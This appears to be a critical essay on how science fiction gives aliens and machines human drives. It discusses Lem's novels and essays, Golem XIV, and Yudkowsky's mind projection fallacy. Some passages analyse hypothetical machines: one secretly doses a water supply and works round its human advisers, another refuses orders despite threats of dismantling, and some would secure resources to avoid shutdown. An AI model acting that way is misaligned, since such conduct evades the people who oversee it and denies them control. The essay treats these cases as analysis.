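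Lem thinks the most telling question is why the aliens' cultures are so uniform. Humans have produced an enormous variety of cultures on one planet, yet nearly every alien civilisation in science fiction is monotonous. He thinks writers modelled these civilisations on a few episodes of human history, such as the Spanish conquests, colonialism and the alliances of empires. *Star Trek*'s habit of giving each species one dominant drive, which the producers found useful, is a later example of this uniformity.

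This objection is difficult to answer because it doesn't depend on a theory of what aliens are like. Some intelligent species might have a uniform culture, for instance if its members inherited most of their behaviour, as ants do. That might account for one or two of the empires, but it wouldn't explain why almost all of them are uniform or why so many resemble Spain.

### The domesticated universe

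Writers can ignore the resources an invasion would take only if travel is easy. In *Cosmology and Science Fiction*, which began as a response to a popular book on astronomy, Lem (1977) argues that they made it easy with two convenient inventions that cut science fiction off from the real cosmos. Unlimited time travel made events reversible, and faster-than-light travel abolished distance. Each author did little damage alone, wanting only a new twist on time travel or a quicker way to the next planet, but together they produced a universe that Lem calls "domesticated".

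One result is that science fiction writers missed a real puzzle. Astronomers listening for signals from other civilisations had heard nothing and were lowering their estimates of how many existed, while novelists went on filling the galaxy with empires. Lem judged that most of these empires had roughly the technology expected on Earth between 2000 and 2300, but the politics and strategy of the nineteenth century. These novelists could imagine no use for the power of a sun except blowing up inhabited planets.

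Lem exaggerates when he says that no civilisation in science fiction uses the energy of stars on the scale astronomers had imagined. *Ringworld* (1970), by the American writer Larry Niven, is about an artificial ring that encircles a star, and it won both of the genre's main prizes.

Lem thinks that stories about cruel aliens, despite their bloodshed, offer a comforting view of the universe. A cruel alien is at least interested in us, so humanity is important enough to persecute, and we can understand and condemn what it does. In real space, people could be killed without anyone intending it. Close to a neutron star, for example, the difference in gravity between one end of a human body and the other would tear the body apart.

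Lem admits that the indifference of the cosmos is hard to write about. No hero can survive near a neutron star long enough to have an adventure, so it seems an author must either distort the cosmos or leave it out. He suggests that writers could invent the cosmology of the future, different from today's but still open to reason.

### What Lem accused American writers of

In his essay on *Roadside Picnic*, Lem argues that science fiction has falsified the cosmos and given its inhabitants no believable motives or cultures. He wants American writers to admit this, but says they deny it and find allies among book buyers used to easy, sensational reading. He mentions these writers only briefly and doesn't name any American stories there.

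Lust is hardly part of Lem's criticism of science fiction's aliens. When he brings up sex in "Cosmology and Science Fiction", he is comparing science fiction writers to pornographers, because he thinks their task has become just as easy. He argues that once a writer has removed every real obstacle to what he wants, nothing in the story has any value. Lem mentions bug-eyed monsters in passing in another essay, "Science Fiction: A Hopeless Case – with Exceptions" (1972), calling them "the embodiment of trash".

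That essay is mostly about the market. American science fiction came out of the pulps, and Lem argues that their economics continued to shape it. Publishers could change a book's title, length and even its text without asking the author. James Blish's *A Case of Conscience* is the length it is because the publisher couldn't print anything longer. John Brunner, an Englishman, complained that he had once needed to write eight novels a year to live comfortably, while Thomas Mann could spend fourteen years on one. Reviewers praised good and bad books alike, and most readers never saw the serious criticism, which appeared in amateur magazines with tiny circulations. Under these conditions, Lem says, even a gifted author learns to write what sells. The publishers' interest in sales had explained the monsters on the covers, and Lem explains the contents in much the same way.

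Lem had read only a limited sample of Western science fiction. Franz Rottensteiner, his agent and the editor of *Microworlds*, writes that Lem knew no modern Western science fiction until the late 1950s and then read some of it, mostly in French translation. Lem relied heavily on reviews by the American critics James Blish and Damon Knight. He also admits that he dismissed the American novelist Philip K. Dick after reading one novel and some short stories, and changed his mind when he read more. Dick became the exception in the essay's title. Lem's claim that virtually all alien cultures in science fiction are alike is the impression of a well-informed but impatient reader.

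The Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) made Lem an honorary member in 1973. In February 1975 he attacked science fiction in a German newspaper, partly in reply to advice that writers were competing for their readers' beer money. "Only an artificial cosmos can compete with beer," he wrote. The SFWA reprinted an English version for its members that October. According to a chronology by two members, Pamela Sargent and George Zebrowski, in Science Fiction Studies' *Notes, Reports, Correspondence*, the membership chairman revoked Lem's honorary membership in February 1976. The chairman cited a by-law that reserved honorary membership for people who couldn't join in the ordinary way, and said that Lem had paid no dues. Two authors had threatened to resign over Lem, and Sargent concluded that the decision in effect punished him for his opinions. The association's president apologised and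 invited him to join as an ordinary member, but he declined.

Some accounts place the affair in 1975, the year the article was published and reprinted. Lem had finished the essay on *Roadside Picnic* by then, so he can't have written it in revenge.

### Humanlike aliens as a literary device

Lem's critics could reply that an alien can be a way of writing about people, and that many authors never intended theirs as a guess about life in space. The philosopher Massimiliano Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, cites the critic Carl Malmgren for the view that a meeting with an alien often serves as a mirror for ourselves.

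Wells's Martians fit this description well. In the first chapter of *The War of the Worlds*, Wells tells readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, and reminds them that European settlers had exterminated the people of Tasmania. He wanted British readers to imagine being invaded. He made the Martians think like colonists because an incomprehensible purpose would have ruined the comparison.

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin made a broader case. Her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969) sends a human envoy to a planet whose people have no fixed sex. Victoria Myers, in an abstract in Science Fiction Studies, shows how the envoy misreads what the inhabitants say to him and only much later manages to understand one of them. These aliens are close to human, which is why the misunderstandings feel like ones that could happen between people. Le Guin argued in a 1975 essay, "American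 SF and the Other", that the alien in science fiction stands for anyone whom the author's own group treats as different, such as women, the poor or people of another race. She warned that to declare another person wholly different from oneself is to deny that person's humanity. (She was also one of the SFWA members who objected to Lem's removal.)

Her warning is sound when applied to people, because human strangers share our ancestry and emotions, and someone who calls them incomprehensible is usually wrong. A real alien might share neither, so her warning is no reason to expect its motives to resemble ours.

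Lem accepted some of this himself. He liked Philip K. Dick's monsters, which he said had "a trace of fragile humanity" that bug-eyed monsters lacked. He also didn't object to crime novels that falsify reality, since nobody reads them for revelations about human nature. He judged science fiction more harshly because its authors claimed to be writing about mankind's destiny and life in the cosmos. A writer who drops that claim can make her aliens as human as she likes, but her readers then have no grounds for treating them as evidence of what real aliens would be like.

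### Preserving the mystery

Lem advises authors who do want to write about real aliens to use a strategy he calls preserving the mystery. The author shows in concrete detail what the aliens do, without explaining what they are or what they want. Lem borrowed the idea from theology. Theologians keep God mysterious by asserting things that seem to contradict each other, for instance that God knew man would fall and yet created him free. A novelist can't do this with aliens, because they are material beings and can't both want and not want to conquer the Earth. But they can seem to, if they believe they are helping us while we experience the help as an attack.

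Military academies teach strategists to assume that the enemy has the most threatening intentions, but Lem thinks a visitor whose behaviour makes no sense is worse than a hostile one, whose attitude is at least clear. He insists that the point of such a visitor isn't to keep readers in suspense.

Lem's model is *Roadside Picnic*. Something has fallen on six places on Earth, including the city of Harmont. Part of the city becomes the Zone, an area full of deadly objects that nobody understands. Nobody has seen the visitors or can be certain that they landed. People who leave Harmont seem to take bad luck with them. After one hairdresser moved away, ninety per cent of his clients died within a year, all from ordinary causes such as road accidents and crime. Lem points out that a physicist might explain the deaths by a local change in the constants that govern probability. He regards the bad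 luck as the ideal puzzle because solving it would reveal nothing about the visitors.

Lem also admires how little the aliens' visit changes society in the Strugatskys' *Roadside Picnic*. Unlike Wells's Martians, who bring down civilisation, the visitors attract smugglers, police, scientists and bus tours. Much of the novel follows a "stalker", who sneaks into the Zone at night to steal objects to sell. Lem thought people would really respond this way, because humanity can't suddenly break with its own history, even after aliens visit.

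In the novel, a scientist called Pilman compares the visitors to people who picnic by the road and leave their rubbish behind. Humans are the animals that creep out afterwards to sniff at it. Lem finds this too kind to the visitors, because one of the six landings hit a city, although cities cover less than one per cent of the Earth's surface. Lem argues that people who picnic near an anthill need only be indifferent to the ants, but travelling a long way to pour petrol over the anthill and set it alight takes malice.

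Lem's main complaint is that the Strugatskys overlooked a third possibility, an accident. An unmanned ship bringing samples of an advanced technology to Earth might have broken up as it arrived. This would explain why nobody saw any visitors, why one man can carry most of the objects, why they lie scattered as if from burst containers, and why so many are dangerous. Nothing harmful crosses the Zone's sharp boundary, which suggests to Lem that the senders had fitted a safety device. The Zone can also make human corpses get up and walk, so the senders apparently knew something about life on Earth. Pilman mentions that the objects might be a gift, but he doesn't consider that the gift might be damaged. Without the damage, the idea seems absurd, and Lem compares it to sending someone an invitation to a ball in a letter bomb.

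The theory is ingenious, but it isn't as clearly better than the picnic explanation as Lem thinks. If six objects fall at random on a planet where cities cover one per cent of the surface, the chance that at least one hits a city is about 6 per cent, a figure Lem doesn't calculate. That is unlikely, but it doesn't suggest malice, and wreckage falling at random would need the same luck. Lem's senders also behave like conscientious human engineers, although his essay argues against giving aliens human minds. They send a present to strangers and take precautions in case it breaks, "as was their duty". He defends the theory as the simplest one available, but it is simple partly because human readers easily understand the motive.

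Lem is more convincing about the ending. On his last expedition, the stalker searches for a Golden Ball that supposedly grants wishes, and somebody has to die in the trap guarding it before anyone can reach it. The Strugatskys told Lem that the resemblance to a fairy tale existed only in human minds. He replied that too many coincidences pointed the same way. By the final pages, readers imagine the visitors after all, again as monsters, though invisible ones.

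Lem draws two rules from these failures. First, readers must never suspect that the characters know something the author is keeping back. For example, everyone in *Roadside Picnic* would know whether a second landing had hit a city, but the authors never tell the reader. Second, the facts must stay balanced between explanations, without pointing clearly to one of them or becoming chaotic.

### Lem's novels and the myth of cognitive universality

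Lem's early books broke these rules. In *The Astronauts* (1951), the inhabitants of Venus had planned to invade the Earth. The critic Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, finds "a certain conceptual schematism" in Lem's science fiction of those years. The plot of Lem's first novel, *The Man from Mars*, is a fight between humans and aliens, much as in Wells, although *New Materialist Considerations about The Man from Mars by Stanislaw Lem* (2023) finds that the novel already expresses disbelief that humans could ever communicate with aliens.

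His mature novels remove the fight or make it pointless. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists study a seemingly living ocean that covers a planet. It alters the instruments they lower into it, but never reacts the same way twice, and generations of research produce no firm conclusion. In *His Master's Voice*, scientists receive what may be a message from the stars and can't read it. The narrator compares the message to "the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines". He also blames what he calls the myth of our cognitive universality, the belief that the human mind is ready to understand any information, even from another world. In *Fiasco* (1986), a human expedition tries to force a reluctant civilisation to talk. Its envoy lands and finds only mounds like termite hills. By the time he realises the mounds are the aliens, he has missed the deadline for reporting back, and his ship bombs the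 planet.

Simons thinks that Lem exposed a real assumption. He argues that most science fiction either ignores the problem of communication or solves it too easily. The aliens speak English, or humans shoot them before anyone can talk to them. Some authors use telepathy. Others rely on mathematics, as Carl Sagan did in his novel *Contact*, where the message begins with prime numbers. Simons objects that prime numbers are a long way from a conversation.

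But Simons also thinks Lem went too far by claiming that contact must fail, rather than that it might. He prefers a middle position, that humans may lack the right questions at first but can sometimes work them out. His best evidence comes from the history of science. When Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that an electric current affects a magnet, physicists had no theory of the effect and lacked even the concepts to describe their results in general terms. Michael Faraday and André-Marie Ampère found those concepts largely by trying things and seeing what happened.

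This reply is fair, but it leaves out an important difference. A wire deflects a compass needle the same way every time, so physicists could repeat the experiment until they found words for it. Scientists studying the ocean on Solaris have no such effect to repeat. Simons seems aware of this, because he opens his article with a remark by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend that the goddess Aphrodite, if she existed, would not sit still for a test of reproducible effects. How pessimistic to be about contact therefore depends a good deal on whether the alien behaves regularly, and nobody can know that in advance. Lem's novels show only that failure is possible, not how likely it is, because he chose how uncooperative his ocean would be.

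Lem's own essays are less pessimistic than his novels. In his essay on *Roadside Picnic*, he assumes that any being in the cosmos has to avoid contradictions in its thinking, and he infers from the wreckage what the senders were trying to do. His argument about the effort of raiding other worlds draws a broader conclusion from fewer assumptions. It requires only that the aliens want something and don't waste enormous effort to get what they could get with less at home. Lem can therefore say that they probably won't come to steal, without knowing what it is like to be one of them or whether they could ever talk to us. The same kind of reasoning could apply to thinking machines, which Lem had also written about.

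## Lem on whether a thinking machine would have human drives

Lem made a similar complaint about thinking machines in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long speculation about future technology published a decade before his essay on *Roadside Picnic*. Its chapter "Intelectronics" covers machines that do intellectual work and draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Lem thought this young science had inherited two old myths.

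The first is the homunculus, the artificial man of medieval legend. Lem thinks it is pointless to argue over whether engineers could copy a human mind. He points out that physicists can now turn mercury into gold but have little reason to, because nuclear energy turned out to be worth far more. Similarly, he predicts that engineers will one day be able to build an exact copy of a living brain, "but no one is going to do it".

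The second myth is the revolt of the machines. Lem says flatly that it won't happen and that no thinking machine will become an "Electronic Antichrist". He traces the fear to old stories about devils. He argues that both myths reduce whatever happens inside the machine to human thinking. He allows that machines above some threshold of complexity might develop a personality, but he expects it to be nothing like ours. He also expects dangers that nobody can yet imagine.

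Lem argues against a machine revolt partly on the reasonable ground that a machine built for some purpose other than imitating people needn't resent its makers. He later said something similar about alien invaders who had no motive to invade. His other claim, that nobody will build an artificial human, is weaker because it is a forecast about engineers and their customers, who often make things they don't need. If somebody did copy a human brain closely enough, the copy would presumably have human drives, including the ones that lead people to revolt. Lem's reasoning therefore covers only machines that aren't modelled on people.

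### Harm without a hostile machine

Lem thought the real danger was the black box, a device whose users know what goes in and what comes out but not how it works. He argued that engineers couldn't build a machine cleverer than themselves by writing out its program in advance, because the program would limit its intelligence. They would have to build it without understanding how it worked. Lem thought this was possible, just as a man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the equations for the jump.

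His first example is a steel mill. The cybernetician Stafford Beer had proposed a mill with an artificial "brain", modelled on a living organism, that would reorganise production whenever supplies, costs or demand changed. An organism's only measure of success is survival, so Lem asks whether the mill may devour its competitors, and whether it should survive by making plastic if the world stops needing steel. Beer left such questions to the owners. Lem replies that the brain would still make moral decisions every time it cut pay or laid off workers to improve efficiency. One such mill could damage a whole economy by doing its job so well that it bankrupted all its rivals. Designers could build a mill that also considered its workers' interests, but it would be a different, less efficient machine.

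Lem then imagines a machine that regulates the economy of an entire country. It predicts that population growth will lower the standard of living, and it learns of a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days on which women can conceive from more than a hundred a year to several. It decides to put the chemical in the water supply, which it has to keep secret because people who knew would drink from wells. Even if the designers foresee this and require the machine to publish its plans so that human advisers can stop them, Lem expects that after a few refusals it will try something less direct, such as making people marry later.

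Eventually the machine finds a method that nobody recognises. A drug that prevents tooth decay also causes a mutation that is harmless alone but lowers fertility when combined with another mutation, caused by a baldness drug. The machine has no information about genes. It detects only that population growth falls as use of the tooth drug rises, and it reports this. The advisers test the tooth drug on animals and find no effect, because the animals haven't also been given the baldness drug. The machine then does all it can to spread the tooth drug.

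A simplified calculation, which is not Lem's, shows why even a trial on people might miss the problem. If one woman in a hundred carries the first mutation, one man in a hundred carries the second, and couples form at random, the two mutations occur together in one couple in 10,000. Once half the women carry the first and half the men carry the second, they occur together in one couple in four.

Lem's machine looks for statistical connections and uses them to keep the economy stable. It has hidden nothing, and Lem insists that it is no "electronic Satan". Because its designers can't foresee every side effect, he concludes that people should use such machines to study society and keep the decisions for themselves.

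The example is contrived, as Lem half admits, but it shows that he didn't mean to reassure readers when he denied that machines would revolt. A machine that keeps getting round its human advisers has much the same effect as a rebellious one. In the terms used here, economic stability is its final goal, and getting past the advisers is an instrumental goal. But the example depends on the machine not understanding what it is doing. A cleverer machine would know about the genes, and whether it told anyone would depend on its goals.

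### Lem's own humanlike robots

Lem's fiction contains many robots with human drives. *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds* (Barnouw, 1979) describes Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors of *The Cyberiad* (1965), as "all too human" in their fondness for instant and final solutions to social problems. One of Trurl's machines insists that two plus two is seven and later threatens him. But *The Cyberiad* is a collection of comic fables, and in a written interview (Csicsery-Ronay and Lem, 1986) Lem says he kept the technological ideas he thought unrealisable for his comic and satirical work. Its robots are therefore poor evidence of what he expected from real machines.

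Lem wrote an essay about robot stories, "Robots in Science Fiction", which Author Wars' *Robots in Science Fiction* entry dates to 1970. The American writer Isaac Asimov had created the best-known robots of the time and given them built-in laws that forbid them to harm people. According to Barnouw, Asimov's robots are condemned to be virtuous, which makes them entirely predictable, while Lem's keep having surprising and crazy ideas.

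"The Inquest", from Lem's stories about the spaceship pilot Pirx, is harder to reconcile with the *Summa* because it isn't a fable. It appeared in 1968, four years after Lem called the revolt of the machines a myth, and its villain is a robot that wants to rule the world. Jarzębski, who calls the story "The Trial", says the humanlike robot Calder forms this ambition once it recognises its perfection. Calder has the abilities of a team of specialists, and nobody can beat it by logic, but it loses to Pirx, a man of average gifts, because it can't understand irrational action.

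Calder's wish to rule people is easy to understand but hard to justify in a robot. Calder could use logic to work out how to gain power, or that power would help it achieve something else. But logic alone wouldn't lead it from the discovery that it is better than people to a wish to rule them. A human might make that leap, because many humans care a great deal about rank. Calder could be the artificial human that Lem said nobody would build, but only if its designers had copied much more than the body, since a robot can look human without having human ambitions.

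The motive makes more sense as a plot device. Jarzębski reads the Pirx stories as a test of mankind, in which human weakness turns out to be a strength. Pirx reflects that our humanity is the sum of our faults. A contest like this needs an opponent whose aims the reader can follow, and a machine that lost interest in Pirx wouldn't be one.

### A strategist that loses interest

In *Golem XIV*, Lem wrote about a supercomputer that loses interest in people's quarrels. It first appeared in 1973 in *Imaginary Magnitude*, his collection of introductions to books that don't exist. *Golem XIV* consists mainly of a foreword, instructions for visitors, and lectures by the supercomputer. Lem added a second lecture, "About Itself", which Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII* entry dates to August 1981.

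In the foreword, a fictional scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explains Golem's origins. The American military wants a machine that can plan strategy better than any general. To keep the machine loyal, its builders give it a commitment to the national interest and to the President's orders. They build these values into its structure rather than teaching them the way people learn a code of ethics, much as evolution gave people a sexual urge that they can't abolish by an act of will. A Professor Patch warns that an advanced computer might still question every value it has been given, but officials ridicule him. A best-seller predicts that the machine will enslave humanity, perhaps in league with a Russian one.

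The professor turns out to be right and the best-seller wrong. GOLEM XII assesses a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him, then insults three members of a Senate commission. GOLEM XIV tells its military staff that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. Another machine, SUPERMASTER, declares that geopolitics is nothing compared with ontology (the study of what exists) and recommends universal disarmament. The United States has spent 276 billion dollars on these machines, which compute with light and which the narrator calls "a set of luminal philosophers".

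Lem keeps the revolt but removes the usual motives for it. His machines stop caring about the job rather than fighting for freedom or for control of the world.

The narrator reasons that practically all human motives are alien to Golem, so it has no interest in power and won't take over. That doesn't follow, because Golem could want power as a means to something else. It later sets about increasing its own intelligence, which presumably takes hardware and electricity, and people control both. A mind that wanted to grow would therefore have some reason to secure its own supply and to avoid being dismantled, even if it didn't care about power for its own sake. The narrator's view needn't be Lem's, though. The steel mill in Lem's *Summa* shows he knew that a machine could crush its rivals without any lust for power.

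Patch's warning is also less plausible than the plot makes it seem. People can understand why evolution gave them a sexual urge and still have it. A mind can reject one of its values because it conflicts with another, but if it gave up all of them at once, it would have no reason to prefer ontology to missiles. The story makes it believable that engineers might fail to install the drives they intended. It gives much less reason to think that intelligence by itself removes drives, though a satire on military spending hardly needs to.

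### How Golem explains human drives

Golem's first lecture is about mankind, which it regards as an accident of evolution. In a comment on the book, Lem says that he holds many of these views himself, though Golem expresses them more emphatically. One is that individual organisms serve only to amplify the genetic code. Genes leave more copies if they build bodies that survive and reproduce, so evolution favours creatures that fear death and desire mates, whether or not these drives make them happy. Lem points out that he published the idea three years before Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, although the American biologist George Williams had argued for a gene-centred view of evolution in 1966.

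If this is where human drives come from, a machine that engineers build for another purpose has no obvious need for them. (Later writers on AI risk relied on much the same point.) But Golem does have a kind of evolutionary history. According to the foreword, engineers stopped constructing each new model and began breeding programs in a national computer network, which produced sixty-five generations in barely a decade.

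Whether the argument applies to Golem therefore depends on which traits this breeding rewarded. Lust would not help programs that never mate, and selecting the cleverest of them wouldn't produce it. But if programs that resisted deletion tended to leave more successors, the breeding might well produce something like a wish to survive. Lem's foreword is vague about how the network selected programs.

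Golem then concludes that all human emotion is redundant, and that people should abandon their humanity to become more intelligent. Lem says he does not share this view and that nobody could seriously hold it. In the 1986 interview he adds that love plays perhaps the main role in his private life, though he doubts that it can save nations. He agrees with Golem about where emotions come from but not about their worth. Lem's position is better, because an emotion that evolved to spread genes can still be worth having.

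### Personality, curiosity and the voice

The instructions for visitors, excerpted on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, say that Golem has no personality or character in any sense that people would intuitively understand. It may behave as if it had both, but for its own reasons, which are largely unknown. The foreword adds that it can take on any personality it chooses through contact with people. Lem says that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can be separated from a personality, and that Golem would find simulating a particular character a constraint on its mind.

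Golem's human voice is consistent with this, because Golem uses human speech to reach people, and that is no evidence that it thinks like them. According to the instructions, in another extract on Lem.pl, Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a human, so it speaks through a device that slows its words down. Three seconds of its thinking are worth about 35 days of human thought. It can compose an hour's talk in a few seconds and store it for delivery, so the audience hears a small and heavily processed part of its thinking.

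Golem's curiosity is harder to explain away, since a mind without a personality can still have motives. Golem prefers philosophy to strategy and chooses to give lectures. It seems to want knowledge for its own sake, as some people do. For most machines, curiosity could be an instrumental goal, because knowledge helps with almost any task, but Golem has abandoned its task. Lem doesn't argue in his comments on the book that any great intelligence would come to enjoy thinking, though one could make that argument.

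When Csicsery-Ronay asked Lem about the geniuses in his later fiction, including Golem, Lem replied that the mental life of such a character "was all me", because he had nowhere else to get it. This suggests that Golem is curious about evolution and the future of intelligence because Lem was. Lem put some faith in Golem's vision because it extrapolated from real successes in computing, but he wanted readers to treat it with some skepticism. Golem says it is only supposing, and Lem said that he "merely supposed about" Golem's suppositions.

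The curiosity is therefore probably a concession to the reader. Lem made no such concession with HONEST ANNIE, a machine in the foreword that was built to surpass every Golem. It receives the usual education for nine months, then cuts itself off and stops responding to anything. The authorities suspect its builders of sabotage, a motive they can understand. HONEST ANNIE fits Lem's advice about preserving the mystery better than Golem does, because readers know what it does but not why. But it gives no lectures, so there would be too little material for a whole book about it.

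## Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on the monster and the torn dress

Loren Eiseley had mocked the idea of space aliens attracted to pretty girls, but he didn't ask why anyone would imagine them that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to answer that question in three short essays in 2008, now collected on the website Read the Sequences. He argues that people see attractiveness as a property of the attractive thing and forget that it depends on who is looking.

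### How the mistake happens

*[SEQ RERUN] Mind Projection Fallacy*, a notice from a later group rereading of the essays, dates the first to 11 March 2008. Yudkowsky begins that essay with the usual magazine cover and remarks that the aliens never go after men in torn shirts. He thinks it very unlikely that a non-humanoid alien with a different evolutionary history would desire a woman.

According to Yudkowsky, the artist probably never asked what the alien finds attractive, because he was thinking about the woman. She looks sexy to him, and she would look less so if her dress weren't torn. Yudkowsky says that people don't make this mistake by reasoning that all minds work alike and so the monster must like women too.

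According to Yudkowsky, the artist's brain stores sexiness as a fact about the woman, like her height and weight. He writes this as "Woman.sexiness", the notation a programmer would use for a value that belongs to an object, which makes no reference to an observer. A monster that looked at a tall woman would see that she was tall, so it seems to follow that a monster that looked at an attractive woman would be attracted to her.

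This would explain how people can make a mistaken assumption they would reject if anyone stated it. Hardly anybody believes that every creature desires women, since cats and horses plainly don't, but the artist never considers the question.

Yudkowsky also mentions *Illegal Aliens*, a comic novel by Phil Foglio and Nick Pollotta in which humans land on a planet of intelligent insects. There the humans see a film advertisement that shows a human carrying off a bug in a delicate chiffon dress, because the insects have made the same mistake about us.

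### Functions of one thing and of two

Yudkowsky gave a more formal version that June in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. He calls the artist Fred and the monster Bloogah. Fred defends his cover by saying that the monster, though an alien, isn't stupid and can see for itself that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales.

Fred's error is to leave something out of a function. A function takes one or more inputs and returns an output, which in this case is a number from zero upwards. Sexiness needs two inputs:

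Sexiness(admirer, thing) = a number

Fred treats it as though it needed only one:

Sexiness(thing) = a number

Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a building is really on the left or right side of the road. The answer depends on the direction of travel.

In his example, the woman scores 5 with Fred and 0.01 with Bloogah, while a slime mould scores 3 with Bloogah. Bloogah therefore rates the slime mould 300 times as highly as the woman and, given the choice, would carry off the slime mould. (Comparing Fred's 5 with Bloogah's 3 tells us nothing, because the two scales have no common unit.)

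Yudkowsky also describes the same facts by giving each admirer a separate function of one input. He numbers the functions arbitrarily to make clear that they can be defined without referring to any admirer. Fred uses Sexiness_20934, which depends only on things like curves, skin and clothing, and Bloogah uses Sexiness_72546. Everyone can then agree that the woman scores 5 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Bloogah could calculate the 5 as well as Fred could, but it doesn't use that function to choose its captives.

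The features Fred likes in the woman are real, and a monster could measure them with enough patience, but Fred's interest in those features is a fact about him rather than about her.

The two descriptions are related by what programmers call currying, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. Addition takes two numbers, so plus(2, 3) is 5. If you supply only the 2, you get a new function, plus(2), which adds 2 to any number. In the same way, Sexiness(Fred) gives Sexiness_20934, and applying that to the woman gives 5. Fred's brain has already supplied Fred as the admirer, so he doesn't notice that an admirer had to be supplied. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] 2-Place and 1-Place Words*, reprints a summary according to which either way of speaking is fine, as long as different observers can have different ways of judging.

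The analysis shows only that Fred's score is not evidence about the value of Sexiness(Bloogah, woman). That value could still be high, so monsters might want women. The reason to expect a low value is biological, since animals evolve to desire partners with whom they can have offspring.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essays first appeared, argued that evolution probably put alien brains together as sloppily as ours, so an alien whose brain got miswired could develop a fetish for humans. Something similar happens with male jewel beetles in Western Australia, which try to mate with brown beer bottles because the colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's wing cases. But the bottle attracts the beetle because it meets the beetle's own criteria for a mate. A woman would attract a tentacled monster this way only if she happened to resemble another tentacled monster. One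 alien might still be attracted to humans by mistake, but that wouldn't explain a whole genre of covers.

### What Jaynes meant, and how far Yudkowsky stretched it

Yudkowsky took the name "mind projection fallacy" from E. T. Jaynes, an American physicist who wrote about the foundations of probability. The fallacy is to treat properties of your own mind as properties of the outside world. Jaynes was mainly concerned with people who treat a probability as a property of an object, when he thought it described what somebody knows.

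Suppose that someone tosses a coin and covers it, and that it has landed heads. A person who hasn't looked should give heads a probability of one half. Another person who has peeked should give it a probability of 1. They disagree about the number and neither is mistaken, although there is only one coin. So the number depends on two things, the event and the state of knowledge of the person judging it, just as sexiness depends on a thing and an admirer. Anyone who looks for the one half inside the coin has made Fred's mistake. (Physicists still dispute whether this covers all probabilities, because radioactive decay may be random no matter what anybody knows.)

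Yudkowsky thinks the error is much more widespread. He finds it in the argument over the real meaning of the word "sound", presumably the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there to hear it. He also accuses Immanuel Kant of it, for saying that space is flat by its very nature, and David Hume, for defining a priori ideas as those that thought alone can discover, regardless of what exists in the universe.

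Yudkowsky's charge against Kant is doubtful. Kant was wrong that space has to be flat, but he held that space is a form the human mind gives to its experience, and he denied that it belongs to things in themselves. It is therefore odd to accuse him of unknowingly projecting his mind onto the world. Yudkowsky could answer that Kant still mistook a limit of his own imagination for a limit on what space could be like, but that is a different error from Fred's.

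Yudkowsky's readers also had trouble finding their own examples. *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* reports a discussion that produced only two, probability and taste. The woman on the cover is an example of the second, where people confuse "I like this" with "this is good". Two examples are enough to make the idea useful, but they don't show that the error is everywhere.

A commenter called John_O made a sharper objection, that projecting a property onto the world and assuming that all minds are alike are separate errors. A person could know that attractiveness is in the mind and still expect the monster's mind to work like ours. A person could also believe that a property is real but doubt that an alien would perceive it, since humans perceive only a small part of what is there and can't see radio waves, for example.

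John_O is right, and his objection exposes a gap in the story about the artist. "She is attractive" doesn't imply "the monster is attracted" unless the monster notices attractiveness and responds to it. Fred assumes this when he says that the monster isn't stupid. So he has made both mistakes, and correcting only one might not change his mind about the cover.

The second mistake is called the typical mind fallacy. Econlib (2012) quotes an account of it that goes back to a nineteenth-century dispute about whether people really see pictures in their minds. Francis Galton gave people detailed surveys and found that some did, while about three per cent had no mental images at all. Both groups had assumed that everybody was like them, and some of those without images had invented strange explanations for what the others were saying. Since people make this mistake about other humans, it isn't surprising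 that they also make it about monsters.

### Whether the artist made any mistake

Some readers replied to Yudkowsky that the cover reflects what its audience finds sexy, not what the monster does. On this view, the monster might want the woman for any reason, and the artist made her beautiful so that the audience would care, because a picture of an alien carrying off a cow would not alarm them.

The history of the covers mostly supports these readers, since publishers wanted young men to stop at the newsstand. An artist like Earle K. Bergey, who had painted pin-ups for years, presumably knew whose taste he was serving. He may well have understood that attractiveness depends on who is looking, and painted the women to appeal to the buyer, whose taste mattered when the monster's didn't. Yudkowsky's remark about men in torn shirts doesn't help decide between the two explanations, since both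 predict that the captives will be women.

Yudkowsky's story about the artist is therefore probably wrong, at least for the artists we know most about. He offered it only as probable and gave no evidence about any particular artist. His analysis of the inference still holds, because it applies to anyone who thinks the monster wants the woman because she is attractive, including someone who only looks at the cover.

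The covers illustrate the fallacy well, but they are weak evidence that it is common. The fans who wrote to *Thrilling Wonder Stories* never questioned the monster's motive, as Yudkowsky's account would predict. But nobody questions the motives of fairy-tale witches either, as Lem noted, and the fans may just have accepted a convention. Yudkowsky mentions no test such as showing the covers to people who have never seen one and asking them what the monster wants and why.

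### From funny suits to other minds

Yudkowsky returned to aliens on 30 July 2008 with *Humans in Funny Suits*, which begins with a mock proof that convergent evolution would make any intelligent alien look human. Intelligence needs hands, the narrator argues, and hands have to come from spare legs, so the alien must have started with four legs and stood up. It needs binocular vision, and therefore exactly two eyes. It has to communicate by sound, so it needs ears and lips, and a face with those would look silly without a nose. The females are always attractive because ugly ones would have fewer offspring, and the aliens speak English because it would be hard to build a civilisation while speaking gibberish.

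Most of the steps start from something an alien might need, such as a way to handle tools, and end with the human version of it. The step about attractive females repeats Fred's error, because the aliens only have to attract each other.

As a reply to scientists the parody is unfair, because Simon Conway Morris didn't argue like this and had real cases of convergence to point to. But Yudkowsky isn't much interested in bodies. He says that the real problem is mind, and that a creature of pure crystal is still a human in a funny suit if she thinks like one, particularly like an English speaker of about the year 2000. He had watched *Psycho* (1960) a few years earlier, and found its buttoned-up Americans more alien than most aliens on television. (A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that films of that period had to follow rules about what they could show, so some of the strangeness belongs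 to the films and not to the people.)

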